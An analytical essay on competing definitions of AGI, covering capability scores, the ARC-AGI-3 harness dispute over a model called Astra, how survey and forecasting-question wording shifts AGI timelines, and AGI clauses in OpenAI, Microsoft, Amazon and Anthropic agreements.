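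The standard for comparison is thus educated adults in general, no longer skilled adults. A system has to meet it on all ten faculties, which makes it harder to meet than it may look. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every faculty can match at least half of the sample, but this understates the achievement. If the faculties were independent of each other, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, though still well below half. A system that passed would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

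Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public. They also concede that nobody has yet shown how far a weakness in one faculty affects performance on real work. A system that cannot plan will presumably struggle with long projects, but how much planning ability a given job requires is still unknown.

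### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over about a century by observing which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper also gives scores for real models.

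| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
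| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

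In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models.

The equal weights are a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that others could be reasonable. How much the choice matters is easy to work out from their scores:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% for long-term memory storage, the rest shared equally | 24% | 51% |
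| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the rest shared equally | 41% | 74% |
| 5% each for those three, the rest shared equally | 20% | 49% |

GPT-5 could thus be halfway or three-quarters of the way to AGI, depending on how much one values what schools teach. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 varies much less, from 27 to 33 points across all rows. The score is therefore better evidence of how much AI improved between the two models than of how much is left to do.

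The weights affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, because it must pass everything to reach 100%. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. It would get 9 points for speed, though a system that retains nothing between sessions hardly seems generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make nearly the same point about their own total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90, as would a system at 90% on all ten, but the second might make a good colleague while the first would forget its colleagues from one day to the next. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

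A straight-line forecast from the two total scores reaches 100 in about 2029, but one from the two memory storage scores, both zero, stays at zero.

A deeper objection is that the definition relies on a theory about people. A person who is excellent at calculus can normally remember what happened yesterday, so a psychologist can infer a good deal from a few tests. But GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and nothing for memory storage, so these abilities evidently don't go together in machines as they do in people. A list designed to describe differences between people may omit something that every person has and an AI lacks. It may also include abilities that hardly matter, since an AI that cured cancer but was slow with a mouse would not be AGI under this definition.

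### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may be no better than a child at learning a new board game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. ARC Prize based its definition of AGI on this proposal.

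The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with puzzles that are new to the test-taker and require only very basic knowledge. In the third version, the player gets no instructions and has to explore a game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. ARC Prize counts the actions a player needs, since each action gives the player experience with the game, so a system that finds the solution by trying everything scores badly.

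People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but an ordinary person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The test also covers only part of Chollet's idea, because it counts the experience a system gains during the game but not before it. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, but people also arrive with decades of experience, so it is hard to say how to count prior experience fairly. Efficiency in actions is also different from efficiency in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same amount would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts.

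### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both setups used the same games but differed in how much the model could remember.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still received a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the previous length.

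ARC Prize's Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for Astra. They mattered most when Astra did little reasoning. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. Astra can clearly work out the rules, since it solved nearly every game with the adapter, so its Standard score must depend heavily on how well it records what it has learned in its notes. When it reasoned for longer, it was quite good at this and invented a kind of shorthand, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

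Both scores can therefore be correct. The Standard score measures how Astra compares with other companies' models under the same minimal conditions. The adapter score measures how well Astra plays when it uses the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which are closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

The fairer condition for a comparison with people is less obvious. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, and a general intelligence would presumably learn to leave itself good notes. But the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. By that rule, the adapter makes the comparison fairer because it gives Astra roughly the memory a person has while playing. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the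 human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

OpenAI's launch announcement mixed the two conditions by listing Astra's 99.9%, with a footnote about its harness, beside Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. The article also admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

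A harness can also contribute too much to a score. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claim 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. ARC Prize did not measure that result, so it is weak evidence about Opus 5, but it raises the question of whether the model or the harness's engineers deserve the credit. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* presents the strict view that such scaffolding is human intelligence, which the model merely executes. This view is persuasive when engineers write strategies for particular games, but much less so for the Provider Adapter, because keeping the model's earlier thoughts is not a strategy for any game. In a separate test with a more elaborate harness, Astra wrote its own maze solver and route planners, so the model built part of the scaffolding itself.

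### Whether Astra is AGI

Brockman, who welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his view that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He attached particular importance to computer use, as Fortune (2026) also reports. This is a sensible criterion because an AI that can operate any program could in principle do most office work. But Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of multi-step workflows, suggests that it would often fail to complete such work.

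Huang was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and promising 400,000 more GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year, after one based on the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, and that he sounded as if he was trying to sell chips. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he didn't define AGI.

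Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games have fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize had also said before it tested Astra that a top score would not prove AGI. Its tests can show that a gap between people and AI remains, but they can't show that there are no gaps, so a sceptic could keep asking for another test indefinitely. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement next, and most people could not do well at either.

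In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses sceptics of shifting the standard from AGI to superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition but now argues from a more demanding list of ten requirements. Forrester's own definition, from August 2025, calls for software that pursues goals autonomously across domains and learns new skills. Forrester published these criteria a year before its verdict, which makes the verdict more credible than Huang's. However, the criteria don't specify a level of performance, so a system can count as AGI while being "just barely competent".

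Two Australian academics rejected the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only the ability to adapt to new problems, and that he would be very surprised if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. His prediction is easy to test, but even if he is right, Astra could still qualify as AGI under a definition that only requires matching people at most cognitive work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if nobody can apply the term, nobody can say that Astra falls short of it either.

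Broader measurements gave a mixed picture of how large an advance Astra was, because its largest gains were in particular areas and its average hardly moved. OpenAI quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying "end of one era, start of another". Astra had a near-perfect score on Epoch's FrontierMath and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. But the testing company Artificial Analysis also combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and on the version of the index that OpenAI cited at launch, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7.

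That unevenness makes Astra hard to place in DeepMind's grid. Its work on prime numbers would be at the top of the narrow column. To be a Competent AGI, it would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and none of OpenAI's launch results gives its percentile among skilled adults. ARC Prize's comparison with people comes closest, but it tested members of the public on a game that none of them had practised. Competent AGI is a reasonable but unproven guess for Astra.

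On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, Astra's result depends mainly on long-term memory storage. If it had full marks for everything else and still nothing for that, it would score 90. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes during long projects and search its earlier work. Something similar might let it recall yesterday's conversation, as the test requires. But Hendrycks and colleagues call searching stored documents a "contortion" that disguises the lack of a real memory, and they suggest a system that adjusts itself as it gains experience. Morris and colleagues would give Astra credit for remembering by any method.

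## How forecasters word questions about human-level AI

Forecasters write resolution criteria for human-level AI by replacing the vague idea with something narrower, such as a list of tests, a vote among experts or a choice an AI company would make. The wording can change people's answers by decades even when the event hardly changes. The clearest evidence of this comes from surveys of AI researchers.

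### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is about full automation of labour, which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance onto a jury. It also tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the machines.

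In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the combined forecast of the 2023 respondents reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI (machines that could do every task) and in 2116 for full automation of labour (machines that could do every occupation). The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the gap also appeared in the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

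| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. But for this to explain 69 years, respondents would have to think it quite likely that some disaster will hold up AI for decades. Another difference is that the question about full automation follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that machines will take over last. This seems a more plausible cause, because picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind specific difficulties that the abstract phrase "every task" does not.

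In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add two possibilities. Respondents may have thought the question about occupations was about actual use, despite the instructions, or they may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. The preprint's data are some evidence against the second possibility, because many AI researchers apparently expect jobs like their own to outlast most others. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

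AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extrapolating. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the 2023 HLMI question than to the 93 years for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but a typical area of AI could reach human level well before the slowest one does.

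### How the format of the answer changes the date

Half of the respondents in 2023 estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both groups were forecasting the same event, but the first group put the chance at 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

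That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The change between surveys with the same wording is therefore more informative than any of the dates.

The headline date also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. That year need not be the median respondent's date. Suppose six of ten researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2040 and the other four are certain that it won't arrive before 2150. The average curve passes 50% by 2040. If two of the six join the other four, it doesn't pass 50% until after 2150. A modest difference in opinion can therefore change the headline date greatly, which may partly explain the gap between tasks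 and occupations. That gap is only ten years at the 10% level, which the 2023 forecast reached in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can also change because different people answered. AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar views. In 2024 about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the surveyed venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the concern that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic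 about what AI can do.

Other surveys have changed the definition itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey that also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". This requires machines to be collectively better than the median person paid to do the work in 2019 at more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET, a database of occupations. The definition sets no condition on cost.

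If the definition is loose enough, some researchers will say AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Doing "a wide range" of tasks is much less demanding than doing "every task", but wording is not the only reason for the earlier dates, because the poll was also small and came almost two years after AI Impacts' last survey.

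### Metaculus and its lists of tests

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and see the combined result. Its two main questions about AGI replace the concept with a list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when someone would publicly describe a single system able to pass four of them. The question originally used the full term AGI, as an older copy shows (Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*). Adding "weakly" was sensible, since the tests are all supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

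| Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Unclear |
| Score at least 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (the Winograd Schema Challenge) | Almost certainly |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | They have the ability, but the condition on training data is hard to verify |
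| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Plausible after Astra's results on unfamiliar games, but it takes a demonstration to settle |
| Do all of this as one system, which can for example explain its own answers | Probably, for a general model with the right harness |

The requirements that keep the question open have little to do with the hardest intellectual work. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath will not struggle with school algebra, but its training data may well include more than ten SAT papers. In a Turing test, a commercial chatbot could give itself away by refusing a request that breaks its developer's rules, even if it could otherwise imitate a person perfectly. On Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, a trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date because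 of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025, but the question was still open after that date.

The second question asks for the first "general AI system", and its tests are ones that at least some humans can pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and participants can exchange text, images and audio.
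- With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model car.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

Again, it has to be a single system. Current models can probably meet the programming threshold and the required average on the knowledge test, but the test also sets a minimum score for every subject, which is a stricter condition. The model car task requires dexterity that chatbots and coding agents don't need, so an AI that did all the world's office work would not resolve the question until someone connected it to capable robotic hands. A user in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries, by contrast, that a rigid system that could never develop a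 truly new ability might pass all the tests.

Either question can resolve through a demonstration, or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If there is a dispute about the weaker question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The stricter question also allows such a vote. Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" is not enough to resolve either question, because he didn't claim that Astra could pass these tests.

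In late July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The middle half of these forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. Other reports for the same date give medians of August 2028 and October 2032, and the difference remains unexplained.

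The stricter question's median has also moved back and forth. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by the end of October 2025. By July 2026 the median was again close to its value a year and a half earlier. In the same period the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, so newcomers may account for part of this movement. The weaker question's median moved less, from April 2027 in August 2025 to October 2027 two months later.

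### A vote, on condition that AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting) and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. For that survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that passes two tests:

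- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies the work, the people for comparison, the year and the price, most of which OpenAI's charter leaves open. However, a footnote in the same post describes the milestone as AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two versions aren't equivalent, since an AI can be better than 90% of lawyers and still be worse than the best one.

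The panellists also forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. If a system met both tests in 2045 but most of the panel didn't agree that it had until 2048, the right answer would be 2048. A similar distinction caused confusion about an earlier result from this panel, and after criticism from readers the institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* to make clear that the figures concerned what panellists would say. The panel is also due to run for only three years, so the vote in a forecast for 2050 is largely hypothetical.

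The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The "if" makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be, because it removes every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never. To put those futures back, one multiplies each conditional probability by 80%:

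| By the end of | Experts' chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. That is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the second and third rows, assuming it rises in a straight line between them. The correction would be larger if the chance of arrival were lower. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 could also report a conditional median of 2050, but would not think AGI more likely than not at any time this century.

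AI Impacts' date of 2042 for HLMI has no such condition, so the fairer comparison is with the institute's date of 2057. HLMI has the earlier date even though it is in most respects the harder target. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions and has to be cheaper than people, while the institute's AGI can skip a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much. The institute's definition is stricter in comparing AI with the 90th percentile and in requiring a commercial product and a majority vote, but these conditions seem unlikely to add 15 years or more. Most of the difference presumably comes from who answered and how they were asked.

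### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a chain of milestones, because it expects AI that automates software work to speed up the development of everything that follows. The main ones are:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
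- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** the system is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** at virtually all cognitive tasks, the system's lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

The test for an automated coder compares a company that has only AI with a company that has only people. An automated coder could therefore be worse than a good engineer at some kinds of work, as long as it made up for this in others. The test captures the AI's overall value without a list of programming skills, but no company will run the experiment, and a company that reached this point might not admit it. The group therefore estimates the date from things it can observe, such as the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, how much AI speeds up engineers,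 and AI companies' revenue. It concedes that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

The test for superintelligence needs a scale that measures how far apart two performers are, as chess ratings do. If the median professional had a rating of 2,400 and the champion 2,800, a superintelligent player would need 3,600, because its lead over the champion must be twice as large as the champion's lead over the median professional. Running a company and writing history have no comparable rating, so for most cognitive tasks, whether a lead is twice as large can only be a matter of judgment.

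These forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group did not settle on this condition until 2026. Before then, its documentation implied that the dates allowed for such delays, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The group's dates, such as one member's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, therefore need the caveat that a deliberate slowdown would make them later.

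### One system under every wording

A hypothetical AI is on sale to anyone and does every desk job better than 95% of the professionals in it, but costs twice as much as hiring them. It learns video games quickly and can pass for a human in conversation if its developer allows it to, but it cannot control a robot.

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Fails | It costs more than people and cannot do physical tasks |
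| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | Fails | It cannot replace a surgeon, and it costs too much elsewhere |
| 2019 survey: human-level machine intelligence | Probably fails | Its price doesn't matter, but physical tasks probably make up more than a tenth of the list |
| Cybernews: AGI | Passes | It does a wide range of intellectual tasks well enough |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Probably passes | Only its training data might give grounds for a dispute |
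| Metaculus: general AI | Fails | It cannot assemble the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Passes | It beats the 90th percentile within the price limit, though the panel still has to agree |
| The same institute's footnote | Fails | The best people are still better |
| AI Futures: automated coder | Probably passes | A leading company could run far more copies than it has engineers |
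| AI Futures: top-expert-dominating AI | Fails | Top experts still beat it |
| AI Futures: superintelligence | Fails | It has no lead over the best humans |

Even at a quarter of the price, the system would meet the same definitions, because both definitions that require AI to be cheaper than people also require physical work. If the developer then added a robot body as capable as the rest of the system, the system would meet the 2019 survey's definition and the criteria of the stricter Metaculus question. It would also reach HLMI and full automation of labour on the same day, although AI researchers' latest forecasts put those two events 56 years apart.

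## Definitions of AGI in contracts and investment

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies at first left that decision to OpenAI's board, later added a profit target and a panel of experts, and then stopped tying payments to technical progress.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's own posts. In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to build products because it thought doing so would change its focus. It decided to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

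OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, which would let it sell its best systems itself or through another company, while Microsoft would lose its rights just as the technology became most valuable. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached, and the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was loose enough that the board could defend many different dates. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying the investors their capped return and going back to running OpenAI for humanity, leaving the investors with no legal recourse. In practice OpenAI had a good reason not to do this, because it still needed Microsoft, its main backer. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*, Microsoft put in roughly $13 billion in return for 20% of OpenAI's revenue and the right to resell its models.

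In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in terms of profit. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration. OpenAI would still have gained from reaching AGI early, but it could no longer end the licence just by pointing to an impressive model.

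The profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than the ability to do people's work. A chatbot could pass by making $100 billion from advertising without doing anyone's job, while a system that did every job better than people could fail if competitors sold equally good systems and drove the price down to cost. The words "ability to generate" also leave room for dispute, since OpenAI might claim that its systems could earn the money long before they had earned it.

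In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an outside check. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, so neither company could settle the matter alone. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights, and its Azure cloud service remained the only one through which OpenAI could offer its API, which lets other companies build on its models. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A verified declaration at the end of 2027 would thus have ended that access three years early. OpenAI still benefited from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

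The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, so those with the most money at stake would in effect still decide. This slightly overstates the problem, because the two companies wanted opposite answers and a panel can refuse. But without published criteria, outsiders could not have judged whether a refusal was reasonable.

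The Decoder also found it ironic that the deal depended on AGI when both chief executives had dismissed the idea. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A single contractual trigger fits the older view much better, because if progress is gradual, the parties will have reason to dispute any date chosen for transferring valuable rights.

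On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved, had not changed. Amazon was becoming a major investor in OpenAI that month, so the statement was presumably meant to reassure people that Amazon's deal had not weakened Microsoft's position. Neither company had published the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion test.

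Two months later the companies announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops sharing its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

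The phrase would hardly be needed unless AGI could previously have affected the payments. If OpenAI still pays 20%, it owes Microsoft roughly $10 billion a year on yearly revenue of $50 billion, the figure reported for October 2026. An AGI declaration that ended the payments two years early would have saved OpenAI about $20 billion, before any effect of the cap. Both companies therefore had reason to avoid a dispute over a term that neither chief executive liked. The new terms allowed OpenAI to sell through Microsoft's rivals and prevented an AGI declaration from ending the payments to Microsoft early.

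### Amazon's conditional investment

In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. Reuters reported that the companies were still negotiating and that it could not verify the terms (CNA, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). After Amazon announced the deal, Tom's Hardware confirmed the $15 billion and $35 billion split in *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*, but relied on The Information for the conditions and described the AGI milestone as undefined.

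If the report was right, OpenAI briefly had two reasons to declare AGI early, because doing so could have loosened Microsoft's hold on it and released Amazon's money. Amazon would have had to pay, but it would have received shares in return, and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity would have let it sell more of OpenAI's products. For both companies, a stock market listing was a much better condition than AGI, because it is hard to dispute whether one has happened.

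Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026) reported on 1 August that Amazon had paid the remaining $35 billion ahead of schedule. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5%. OpenAI had not listed by then, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported in November that OpenAI did not plan to list until 2027. OpenAI had not publicly declared AGI either, since Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" came a month after the payment. So either Amazon waived the condition, OpenAI met it without announcing it, or the final contract differed from the reported one. The payment is therefore not evidence that Amazon believed AGI had arrived.

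### Powerful AI in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, counting a further $26 billion of private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

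A company selling shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus. Anthropic's confidential draft from September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, described "Powerful AI" as a future technology that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". It would also cooperate with other AI systems, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

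This version is in some ways more demanding than the definitions in Amodei's essay and the 2025 White House submission. The draft covers "nearly all" fields instead of "most" and restores cooperation between systems, which the submission had dropped. However, Reuters' account doesn't mention the millions of copies or their speed. The definition Anthropic offered investors closely resembles the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI, though Anthropic uses a different term.

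Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, states that the company's legal purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording sets no threshold, so Anthropic's duties do not change when it builds powerful AI. The cover also states that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy, so investors cannot assume that an official has checked its capability claims.

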